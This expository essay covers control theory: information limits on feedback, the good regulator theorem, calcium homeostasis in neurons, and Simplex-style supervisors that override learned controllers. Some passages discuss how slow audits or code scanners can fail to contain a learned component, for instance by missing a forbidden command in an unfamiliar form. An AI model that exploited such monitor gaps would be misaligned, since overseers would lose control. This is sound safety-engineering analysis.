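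The general result is the data-rate theorem. A linear system's deviations can be separated into patterns, each of which grows or shrinks by its own factor at every step. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts, the smallest sufficient capacity is the sum of the logarithms of the growing patterns' factors. Two patterns that each double at every step therefore need more than 2 bits per step in total. According to *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017), this critical rate is the same under the different disturbance models researchers have used for linear systems. Touchette and Lloyd found a similar requirement for a chaotic system, where the measurement has to supply at least as many bits per step as the system's expansion adds.

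Deviations that shrink by themselves add nothing to the sum. A plant with a million such deviations and one that doubles each step needs just over 1 bit per step, so the information needed depends on instability rather than size alone. Even an unstable plant can need little information: the X-29's growth rate of 6 per second requires about 8.7 bits per second, a trivial amount for a flight computer.

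The limit can matter when measurement is slow. Suppose a fault in a learned component doubles every day and an auditor gives one pass-or-fail verdict a week. The fault then doubles seven times for each bit of information the auditor supplies, so no correction rule that relies only on those verdicts can keep it within bounds.

### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

Another result seems to require much more of a controller. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a controller, which they called a regulator, that picks an action for each state of a system. The state and the action together determine the outcome, and in their analysis a regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

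To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. If it always took the action that leads to A in that state, the outcomes would be more lopsided and their entropy lower, so it can't have been successful. It may still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't lower the entropy, and the simplest regulator always takes the same one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets one outcome five times in six and another outcome one time in six, an entropy of 0.65 bits, which falls to zero if it always takes the action that leads to the more common outcome.

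The theorem shows that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called such a function a model. Most people would expect more of a model. If a controller always shuts the plant down, its action never changes, so it is a function of the state, and its outcomes have zero entropy. By this definition, the controller is a good regulator and a model of any plant. Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. He makes the same objection to the internal model principle, a separate result about copying the pattern of a disturbance.

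The theorem falls short of its title in other ways. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. It also treats predictable, low-entropy outcomes as good ones, so a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 °F (177 °C) would count as a good regulator. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered all of these unnecessarily complex.

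Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's original paper might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He then looked for conditions under which a controller must store a model. In his version, the controller receives information in two rounds. It keeps a summary of the first round, and the second determines which task it faces. Wentworth assumed that the controller decides optimally, that its summary is as small as optimal decisions allow, and that the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different states of knowledge would call for different decisions in at least one task. Under these assumptions, the summary must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the first round of information.

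A forecaster might study data in the morning and learn only in the afternoon what she has to predict. If the question could be about any aspect of the weather, her notes have to preserve all the information the data contained about the weather. A yes or no is enough if the question is always whether to grit the roads that night. Wentworth's conditions therefore don't imply that a thermostat must contain a model, because it has only one task. They come closer to describing a general-purpose learner, which has to store information before it is given the task that will use it.

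*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what "having a model" means. It starts with a set of good states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. A controller is a good regulator if it and its environment, once in some collection of good joint states, never leave that collection. An observer can then assign each state of the controller a "belief", which is the list of environment states paired with it in the collection. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always update consistently as the controller acts and takes in new readings. The proof covers systems that move in discrete steps without randomness, and it doesn't require the controller to observe everything.

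The beliefs may be trivial, though. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so its belief never changes. An observer can also attribute beliefs to a simple thermostat, one for "heater on" and another for "heater off". The theorem lets the observer attribute a model to any working controller, but it doesn't require a designer to build one. Virgo and colleagues explicitly reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always start by building a model.

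### Can a simple controller govern a complex learner?

These results suggest a quick argument against simple controllers. A large neural network can behave in far more ways than a simple controller can respond, so by Ashby's law the controller can't counter them all. And if a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, the controller would have to be about as complex as the network. Ashby made a similar leap when he wrote that, by his law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man. He added that this remained to be tested.

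The argument fails for a thermostat, which has two actions and no description of the air, yet regulates a room with about 10²⁷ molecules. The molecules' individual motions make no difference to the temperature, so they don't count as separate disturbances. A thermostat also has more options than its two actions suggest, because one on-or-off decision a minute gives 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions in an hour, even though its rule fits in a sentence. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* likewise points out that a bacterium copes with a complex environment by moving at random and only speeding up or slowing down. The page rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, because that version leaves out variety that dies away by itself.

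A thermostat can respond only after an error occurs. Conant and Ashby called this kind of control primitive because some variation always remains. A cow can respond sooner. When icy air blows past it, nerves in its skin detect the cold before its blood cools, so its blood temperature at first goes up. But in most rooms a small swing in temperature does no harm, so the thermostat's simpler method is good enough.

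The quick argument fails as a general rule, but it holds for some targets. Suppose a learned component answers four-option questions and the controller has to make every final answer correct. The controller needs only four possible responses, which is easy to arrange, but it lacks the information to choose among them. If a checker marks an answer wrong and the other three are equally likely, picking the right one takes another 1.58 bits. The controller can get this information by submitting other answers to the checker, but someone then has to supply a checker that can recognize the right answer to every question. Withholding wrong answers is easier because it needs only one reliable right-or-wrong verdict per question.

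A learner's complexity matters when it produces differences that affect the controlled variable and that the controller can't detect. A thermometer responds to any change in the room's temperature, whatever caused it. A program that scans a language model's code for forbidden commands may miss the same command in an unfamiliar form, and giving the program more ways to respond won't help. If it can't tell harmful code from harmless code, it has to block both to be safe, which makes the system less useful.

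## Setpoints over variable parts in nervous systems

A neuron keeps working while it replaces the proteins in its membrane, which last from hours to weeks. Two animals of the same species can have quite different amounts of these proteins, yet some circuits produce much the same output in every healthy adult. Researchers have studied one such circuit, which is small and controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters, in unusual detail.

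### Similar rhythms from different circuits

The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles at the stomach's exit. Three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, and the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. How a neuron fires depends on its ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms such as sodium, potassium and calcium cross the membrane. A neuron has several types of channel, and the conductance of each type measures how easily current flows through it. The synapses between the neurons also differ in strength.

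To find out how precisely an animal must set these quantities, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two neurons and six of the third. Four synapses could each take five strengths and the other three could take six, from zero to a strength that nearly dictates the receiving neuron's voltage. All the combinations made 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

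About 20% of these circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. To pass, a circuit had to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from the second neuron in the firing order to the third, was almost always weak.

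Narrowing the target further made little difference. Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and most of the synapses still covered the full range. The pacemaker neuron varied less because it largely determined the circuit's speed.

The parts still matter, because they have to suit one another. Nearly 98% of the combinations failed the strict test, and circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed. Achard and De Schutter (2006), in *Complex Parameter Landscape for a Complex Neuron Model*, found the same in a detailed model of a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum. Twenty very different sets of 24 channel densities closely reproduced the cell's firing, but changing a single density by 5% could ruin a good model,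 and a model halfway between two good ones was sometimes bad.

Real neurons also vary, though over a narrower range than the simulated synapses. Achard and De Schutter cite measurements from one type of pyloric neuron in crabs, whose potassium currents and messenger RNA for the corresponding channels differed two- to four-fold between animals. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how animals build theirs. The simulations show that many combinations work, but they contained no controller, and an animal still has to find a working combination and stay near it while its channels are replaced.

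### A regulator that measures calcium

In *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, O'Leary, Williams and colleagues proposed a mechanism that could do this. It uses the calcium level inside the cell as its sensor. Calcium enters through channels that open when the neuron is active, so the average level indicates how active the neuron has been.

The setpoint comes from the cell's chemistry. Suppose the cell makes a regulatory molecule at a rate that depends on calcium and removes it at a constant rate. The amount of the molecule can hold steady only at the calcium level where production equals removal, and that level is the setpoint. The actuator is channel production, because the regulatory molecule controls how quickly the cell makes the messenger RNA it uses to build channels. The cell makes more channels of every type when calcium is too low and fewer when it is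 too high.

In simplified form, for each channel type *i*,

*τ*ᵢ d*m*ᵢ/d*t* = *C*\* − *C*

*τ*_g d*g*ᵢ/d*t* = *m*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ

where *C* is the average calcium level, *C*\* the target, *m*ᵢ the amount of RNA and *g*ᵢ the conductance. The time constants *τ* determine how quickly each quantity changes. The first equation is integral action, with the RNA as the running total of the calcium error.

Every channel type accumulates the same error, but at its own speed, so conductances that all start near zero grow in fixed proportions, with *g*ᵢ/*g*ⱼ = *τ*ⱼ/*τ*ᵢ. A type with half the time constant of another ends up with twice the conductance. The calcium target determines how far the conductances grow, and their proportions largely determine what kind of neuron develops, such as one that fires in bursts or single spikes at a steady rate.

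O'Leary and colleagues argue that one regulator probably has to control all the channel types. If two integrators measured the same calcium level but had different targets, at least one would always have an error, and its accumulated error would grow without limit. Yang and colleagues (2022) found evidence, from models and experiments on neurons, that several feedback loops work in parallel. Both can be right, because loops that measure different quantities can have different targets without conflict if the cell has enough ways to adjust.

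To test the regulator in a network, O'Leary's group simulated a pyloric circuit in which each neuron adjusted its own channels and synapses. In 507 runs from random starting points, 99.6% of the networks developed a stable three-phase rhythm. The researchers then added a leak that silenced the pacemaker neuron. This stopped the rhythm in 99.2% of the networks, and 93.5% later recovered it. The success rates were high partly because the researchers had tuned the time constants by hand and then searched for values that worked reliably.

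A living pyloric circuit also recovers after experimenters cut it off from the rest of the nervous system. Its rhythm stops, then returns over several days (Stolting and Beer, 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*). But the calcium regulator can't explain every recovery. When experimenters nearly doubled one potassium current in lobster neurons, another current rose and cancelled most of the effect, a response that Prinz and colleagues classify as independent of activity.

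The calcium regulator is a fixed rule that raises or lowers channel production in set proportions. It tunes the channels, but they do not learn from examples or success. The brain's reward system is a different kind of controller because it steers learning.

### Meeting the calcium target and losing the rhythm

The regulator controls calcium, and doing so normally also maintains the firing pattern the animal needs. O'Leary and colleagues deleted single channel types from model neurons to test whether it still would.

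| Normal firing | Deleted channel | Just after the deletion | Once calcium is back at its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | H-type | Silent | Bursts |
| Bursts | T-type calcium | Silent | Steady single spikes |
| Steady spikes | Slow calcium | Slightly different rate | Rate corrected |
| Steady spikes | T-type calcium | Faster spikes | Silent |

In the last case, the regulator caused most of the damage. The neuron was still firing after the deletion, but it fell silent because the regulator kept adjusting the other channels until calcium reached the target.

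A calcium channel is part of both the sensor and the plant. Without it, each spike brings in a different amount of calcium, so the same calcium target corresponds to different firing. Feedback can't correct this, for the same reason that Black's amplifier couldn't correct a change in its feedback path.

Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, varied the conductances of a model neuron with eight channel types and marked every combination that gave the target calcium level, at which the regulator can stop adjusting them. Some of these neurons burst normally, but others burst abnormally, fired steadily or were silent. A silent neuron can meet the target if its voltage settles where a few calcium channels stay open and let in a constant trickle of calcium. The regulator then detects no error and leaves the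 conductances unchanged.

The same regulator compensates well for growth. A larger membrane dilutes every channel type by the same factor, and the regulator restores them all in proportion without measuring the cell's size. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues tested this on 635 model neurons. In about 80% of the states where the regulator could settle, the burst period and the fraction of each cycle spent bursting were within 20% of their original values. After random disturbances, recovery depended on how unevenly the channel types had changed, and little on the average size of the change. A neuron can therefore recover from a large change in size but fail to recover from a smaller change to one channel type.

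Neurons that look alike beforehand can also respond differently to the same ion-channel deletion. Srikanth and Narayanan (2023), in *Heterogeneous off-target impact of ion-channel deletion on intrinsic properties*, generated 4,000 random models of neurons from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and kept the 78 that fell within the normal range on seven electrical properties. They gave each a calcium regulator and then deleted its 11 active channel types, one at a time. Where a deletion disturbed calcium, the regulator brought it back to the target. But the same deletion changed other properties by different amounts in different neurons.

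*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such differences "cryptic" because they don't show in the circuit's output until something disturbs it. Artificial neural networks with equal scores can also have hidden differences, as the 50 image classifiers did. The kind of disturbance also matters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a follow-up that used 100 pyloric models with similar outputs, found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels.

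### How local targets can preserve a firing order

The pyloric neurons have to fire in the right order, but a regulator that measures one neuron's average activity cannot detect that order. If two neurons with equally long bursts swapped places in the cycle, both averages would stay the same. It is therefore puzzling that the order comes back.

Stolting and Beer studied this in a simpler model, with three neurons and 15 adjustable numbers. They used an evolutionary search to find 100 different circuits with the right order and realistic timing. They gave each circuit a regulator that adjusted the excitability of two neurons, each based only on its own activity, and searched for the targets that worked best. For 71 circuits, they found a regulator that restored the order after every disturbance they tried. For 26, the best one they found worked after some disturbances, and for 3, none worked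 after any.

This is because the regulator adjusts only two numbers, so it can't reach most of the possible circuits, including many that have the right averages but the wrong order. Regulation succeeds reliably if every circuit in which the regulator can settle has the right order. For 80 of the 100 circuits, at least one pair of targets met this condition. For 14, every pair of averages that a working circuit could produce also occurred in some reachable circuit that didn't work, so no pair of targets could be fully reliable.

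One circuit failed because of a reversed sign. Wherever the circuit had the right order, making one of its neurons more excitable lowered that neuron's average activity, so each correction pushed the circuit further away.

In this model, regulators did worse when they accepted a wider range of activity. The wider range added no new working endpoints, and it let the regulator settle in circuits that had stopped oscillating. The best regulators had narrow targets, even though these excluded many circuits that would have worked.

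For any controller that regulates one quantity in order to control another, someone has to show that, among all the states the controller can settle in, the measured quantity is right only when the wanted one is. The controller's own readings can't show this, because they look the same whether the wanted quantity is right or wrong.

### A second controller on the same channels

An animal sometimes needs a neuron to change its firing pattern. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, cause this change by altering some of the neuron's channels. The calcium regulator acts on the same channels and may undo the change.

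Fyon and Drion (2026), in *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*, simulated the conflict in 200 neurons that all fired steadily but had different conductances. They first switched the neurons to bursting with a one-off change to two channel types. Bursting raised the calcium level, so the calcium regulator reduced the channels in the proportions that suit steady firing. Calcium returned to its target, but some neurons stopped bursting and others burst irregularly or in an altered way.

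Fyon and Drion then replaced the one-off change with a second feedback loop. It repeatedly calculates the values the two conductances need for the neuron to burst, given its other conductances, and adjusts them much faster than the calcium regulator acts. With both loops running, the neurons kept bursting and calcium still returned to its target. The two loops also sustained a slow rhythm in a five-neuron network, where the rhythm had collapsed after the one-off change.

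The two loops can succeed together only if some combination of conductances satisfies both. Fyon and Drion tested this by blocking one channel type at a time in 200 bursting neurons. Blocking the H-type channels stopped none of them from bursting. Blocking the T-type calcium channels stopped half, all of which recovered, although the same loss had left O'Leary's bursting neuron firing single spikes. Blocking the calcium-activated potassium channels stopped more than half. Nearly all of these recovered, but only after the researchers changed the second loop's target, and their bursts remained abnormal. Blocking the sodium channels stopped every neuron permanently, because no other channel can start a spike. Calcium also never returned to its target.

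The second loop succeeds partly because it has much more information than the calcium regulator. Fyon and Drion cite evidence that real neuromodulation depends on a neuron's activity, but they don't model how a cell would obtain the values of all its other conductances.

### Variation that movement leaves alone

Movement offers a similar case on a scale of seconds, and here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a person presses on a sensor with two fingers and tries to produce a total of 10 newtons (N). Over many attempts, each finger's force has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is −0.9, so that when one finger presses harder, the other usually eases off. Then

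variance of the sum = 1 + 1 + 2(−0.9) = 0.2

variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2(−0.9) = 3.8

The total force has a standard deviation of about 0.45 N, compared with 1 N for each finger. If the fingers varied independently, the total's standard deviation would be 1.41 N.

The uncontrolled manifold method, which Scholz and Schöner set out in 1999, uses this pattern to test what a person is controlling. The researcher proposes a controlled variable, here the total force, and finds all the combinations of finger forces that leave it unchanged. On a graph of one finger's force against the other's, the combinations that add up to 10 N form a straight line, which is the uncontrolled manifold. The researcher then divides the variance between attempts into a part along the line, which doesn't affect the total, and a part across it, which does. In the example these are 1.9 and 0.1, half of the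 variances above because of how distances on the graph are measured. Much more variance along the line than across it suggests that something is stabilising the total.

Scholz and Schöner applied the method to people getting up from a chair. The joints varied from one attempt to the next in ways that kept the body's centre of mass on a steady path. The height of the head appeared to be no more controlled than the joint movements.

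The result can depend on how the researcher measures the parts. If the two fingers varied independently, the variance would be 1 in both directions. Recording one finger's force in half-newtons would change it to 3.4 along the line and 1.6 across, and the fingers would seem coordinated. This problem does arise with joints, because researchers can reasonably define joint angles in more than one way.

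Todorov and Jordan (2002) explained why a good controller would leave some variation uncorrected. Muscles are noisy, and the noise grows with the strength of the command. Let *e* be the error in the total force, let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the corrections to the two fingers, and suppose that each correction misses by a random amount with standard deviation *σ* times its size. If the misses are independent, the expected squared error afterwards is

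(*e* + *u*₁ + *u*₂)² + *σ*²(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

which is smallest when *u*₁ = *u*₂ = −*e*/(2 + *σ*²). The difference between the fingers doesn't appear in this rule. With *σ* = 0.2 and forces of 6 and 5 N, the controller takes about 0.49 N off each finger, and one finger still presses 1 N harder than the other.

If the forces are 6 and 4 N, the total is already right, so it is best to make no correction. Evening them out to 5 and 5 N would take two corrections of 1 N, and the noise in those corrections would add an error to the total with a standard deviation of 0.28 N. Todorov and Jordan called this the minimal intervention principle, under which a controller corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task. Which deviations interfere depends on the goal. If uneven forces tired one finger, a controller that also aimed to limit fatigue would correct the difference as well.

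In these cases the controller keeps the regulated quantity steady, within its limits, while the rest varies. A person who keeps total finger force at 10 N may still crush something fragile under one finger, because that finger's force varies as much as before.

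## Supervisors that override a learned component

A supervisor can override a learned component's proposed action before the plant carries it out. Feedback corrects an error only after it appears, which is too late if the first error is a crash. To override reliably, the supervisor needs a substitute that is known to work and a rule for when to use it.

### The parts of a Simplex system

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) write in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that its original purpose was to let engineers upgrade a control system safely while it was running. The plant had to stay safe even if the new software turned out worse than the old.

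A Simplex system has a learned controller that performs the task and can be arbitrarily complex. (In the early systems, this controller was complex, unverified software.) The system also has a separately checked fallback that keeps the plant safe but may perform the task badly or not at all. The supervisor decides at each step which of the two controls the plant.

No fallback can rescue the plant from every state. The states from which it can still keep the system safe make up its recoverable set, and the supervisor's rule follows from that set:

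1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The supervisor works out every state that the action could lead to by the next decision.
3. If all those states are in the recoverable set, the plant carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action.

Checking that the next state is safe wouldn't be enough. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

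### Why the rule keeps the system safe

Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the plant's next state after it takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *β*(*s*) be the fallback's action in state *s*. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set *R* as the largest set of safe states that the plant never leaves while the fallback controls it. So if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is also in *R*.

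The proof is by induction. Suppose the plant is in *R* at some step. If the supervisor permits the learned controller's action, the next state is in *R*, because that is the condition for permitting it. If the supervisor blocks the action, the fallback acts, and the next state is in *R* by the second property. So a plant that starts in *R* stays in *R*, and it never reaches an unsafe state because *R* contains none.

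The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its actions, so it holds for every version of the controller and every run. It does require the plant to start in *R*, predictions of the next state to be correct, and the fallback to work as described. It needs further conditions if the supervisor observes the plant poorly, or if the supervisor sometimes errs and faces the same proposal repeatedly.

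According to Maderbacher and colleagues, the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. This leaves out most of the work, which is proving that the fallback keeps the plant safe indefinitely. The usual methods can't always find such a proof.

### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a learned driver approaches a wall at 20 m/s and the fallback is full braking, which slows the car at 8 m/s². A car with speed *v* and deceleration *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), which is 25 metres here. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance in which the stopping distance is no more than the distance to the wall.

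The supervisor decides every 0.1 seconds, and in the meantime the driver may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². If the supervisor lets the driver continue, then by the next decision the car may have

- covered 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m
- reached 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 20.3²/16 = 25.756 m to stop.

The sum is about 27.8 metres, and the supervisor must take over at any shorter distance. If it waited until the car was 25 metres away, the driver could use the last tenth of a second to accelerate, and the car would hit the wall at 6.7 m/s despite full braking.

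| Brakes | Time between decisions | Supervisor must take over at |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0.1 s | 27.8 m |
| 4 m/s² (ice) | 0.1 s | 53.5 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1 s | 54.6 m |

A slow supervisor needs about as much room to stop the car as a supervisor on an icy road. If the road is icy but the supervisor assumes dry-road braking, it will take over 27.8 metres from the wall and the car will hit it at 13.3 m/s. Even if the learned driver has not changed, the guarantee fails because the fallback braking is weaker than the proof assumed.

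The limit of 3 m/s² comes from the engine, so retraining the driver doesn't change it. But it is a worst case, and if the driver proposes to hold a steady speed, a supervisor that checks the actual proposal can wait until 27 metres to override it. Phan and colleagues describe both approaches. The supervisor can shrink the recoverable set by the most that any action could change the state in one step, or it can simulate the proposed action. If the plant is unpredictable, the supervisor has to calculate every state that the proposed action might lead to.

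### The same rule in a fighter jet

The varying component can also be a person. F-16 pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air Force Magazine reports that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which works like Simplex with a pilot in place of the learned controller.

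The fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The supervisor constantly calculates the path this manoeuvre would follow and compares it with a map of the terrain ahead. If the path is about to meet the ground, the supervisor carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16. None could help an unconscious pilot, and they often went off too early, which annoyed conscious pilots, who ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flight hour didn't change. The Auto GCAS team therefore decided that their system had to be "nuisance free" as well as automatic.

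Test pilots flew at the ground at many different angles to find out when a takeover would be a nuisance. They didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too little for a pilot but enough for the computer. An earlier takeover would leave more room for error, but it would interrupt ordinary flying and could lead pilots to disable the system, which would remove the guarantee.

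The fallback made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters. If those pull-ups were independent and typical, the failure rate is probably below 0.2%. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system had begun to recover the aircraft by the time the student came round.

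These counts come from organisations that built or bought the system, and they exclude crashes it failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but the laboratory helped develop the system.

A fallback that avoids one hazard can cause another. Pulling up could send the F-16 into a second aircraft, so the engineers gave a separate system for mid-air collisions nine manoeuvres to choose from, including one that pushes the nose down. They then had to make sure that neither system would steer the aircraft into the danger the other was meant to prevent. Two supervisors that are each safe alone may be unsafe together, because neither one's recoverable set accounts for the other's hazard.

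### Doing without a verified fallback

Engineers can often verify only part of the recoverable set, because verification methods tend to overestimate how far the plant might stray, and the overestimates build up over time. The system is still safe, but the supervisor takes over when it doesn't need to.

Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven set while the system runs. When the learned controller proposes an action that leads outside the set, the fallback takes over as usual. The software then tries to prove that the fallback could have handled the state the rejected action would have led to. If it succeeds, it adds that state to the set and permits the action next time. Otherwise, it looks for a "patch", a short sequence of commands that leads from that state back into the set.

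Their method can also enforce some deadlines, such as a rule that a quantity must return to its normal range within a set time. They know of no earlier Simplex work that did more than keep the plant out of unsafe states. The method can enforce a deadline only if the fallback can meet it.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor that does not need a verified fallback. The supervisor stores a complete plan that it has already checked. At each step, the learned controller proposes a command, and a second, unverified controller adds the commands that should follow it. The supervisor tests the whole sequence on a model of the plant. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or if the test takes too long, the plant carries out the next command from the stored plan.

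In the car example, the stored plan might be to hold speed for a tenth of a second and then brake until the car stops. Suppose the learned driver proposes to accelerate, and the second controller wrongly adds "then coast". The supervisor finds that the car would hit the wall under this new plan and rejects it, so the car continues with the stored plan.

The safety proof is again an induction, but over plans instead of states. The supervisor starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with others that are also permanently safe, so it always has one. Both controllers can therefore be wrong every time without causing an accident. The proof requires an accurate model of the plant and a safe plan at the start. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, note that one starting plan should be much easier to supply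 than a fallback that works from every state the learned controller might reach. They also warn that the method works poorly for a plant if the tests often time out, because the system then keeps returning to its old plan.

"Safe for ever" is easy to check for a car, which can stop at the roadside and stay there. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, but they can fly in circles that don't cross. For robots on a flat floor, the two papers by this research group use geometry. If no two robots are too close and their straight-line paths never cross, they can keep going without colliding. In one simulation, 15 F-16s had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks flew them directly, two collided. With Black-Box Simplex, the same kind of network got all 15 across, and they stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

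The safety theorem holds for any learned controller, but a supervisor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy it. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second result: the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and if the second controller and the supervisor never miss a safe plan that starts with one of those commands.

### Handing control back

In traditional Simplex, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. But handing control back too readily causes repeated switching. For example, if the supervisor takes over from the learned driver 27.7 metres from the wall, then after a tenth of a second of braking the car is 25.7 metres away and has slowed to 19.2 m/s, so the ordinary rule would let the driver accelerate again. A tenth of a second later, the supervisor would have to take over once more.

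Neural Simplex uses a stricter rule for returning control to the learned controller. The supervisor either simulates that controller for some time ahead and returns control only if the simulation shows no need to intervene, or waits until the plant is well inside the recoverable set. This choice affects how smoothly the system runs but not its safety, as long as the supervisor still checks every action.

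While the fallback is in charge, Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller. The controller continues to propose actions, which the system simulates without carrying out. The system heavily penalizes unrecoverable proposals and rewards the others for performance. Retraining changes the controller before it regains control, but the safety proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves. Retraining only reduces how often the fallback steps in. The method assumes that the controllers have access to the plant's full state.

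### Intervening gradually

A Simplex supervisor either leaves the learned driver alone or brakes fully. Control barrier functions allow something in between. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it, and the supervisor permits only actions for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. When *h* is close to zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the inequality holds at every moment, *h* is always at least as large as *h*₀e^(−*αt*), where *h*₀ is its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

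For the car, let *h* be the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the wall. If the car accelerates at *u*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*), and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 20 m/s on a dry road, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Limit on acceleration, *α* = 1 per second | Limit on acceleration, *α* = 5 per second |
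|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | none in practice |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² | none in practice |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

With the lower *α*, the supervisor requires gentle braking at 40 metres, long before a Simplex supervisor would act, while with the higher *α* it intervenes later and more sharply. If the driver commands an acceleration above the limit, the supervisor replaces it with the nearest permitted one, as in the safety filter that Du and Chan describe.

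The method requires a reliable equation for how the plant moves, and that equation fails on ice, as before. It also requires that some available action always satisfies the inequality. Full braking always does here, because it keeps the spare distance constant. With several obstacles there might be no such action, because one inequality could require the car to steer left and another to steer right. A computer checks the inequality only at intervals, so a real supervisor needs extra margin for the time between checks.

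### Letting the supervisor use what the learned part sees

A supervisor may also intervene needlessly because it lacks information. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars, pairs a neural network with a simple obstacle detector. The detector uses laser measurements and is certain to find any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If the network misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the car brakes to a stop. But the detector can't determine which lane the obstacle is in, so the car may also stop for a vehicle parked beside the road.

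*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information flow both ways between the supervisor and the learned part. When a plan violates a constraint, the supervisor reports which one, and the learned part can produce another plan before the supervisor uses the fallback. This can't make the system less safe, because the supervisor checks the second plan as strictly as the first. The flow in the other direction is riskier, because the supervisor uses the learned part's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide whether an obstacle matters. Safety standards normally forbid a safety system from relying on unverified learned outputs.

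Bansal's group proved that the car stays safe when only the obstacle network fails, provided that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. They also showed that the supervisor must not use anything that feeds into the obstacle network, because otherwise a single fault could disable both the network and the supervisor.

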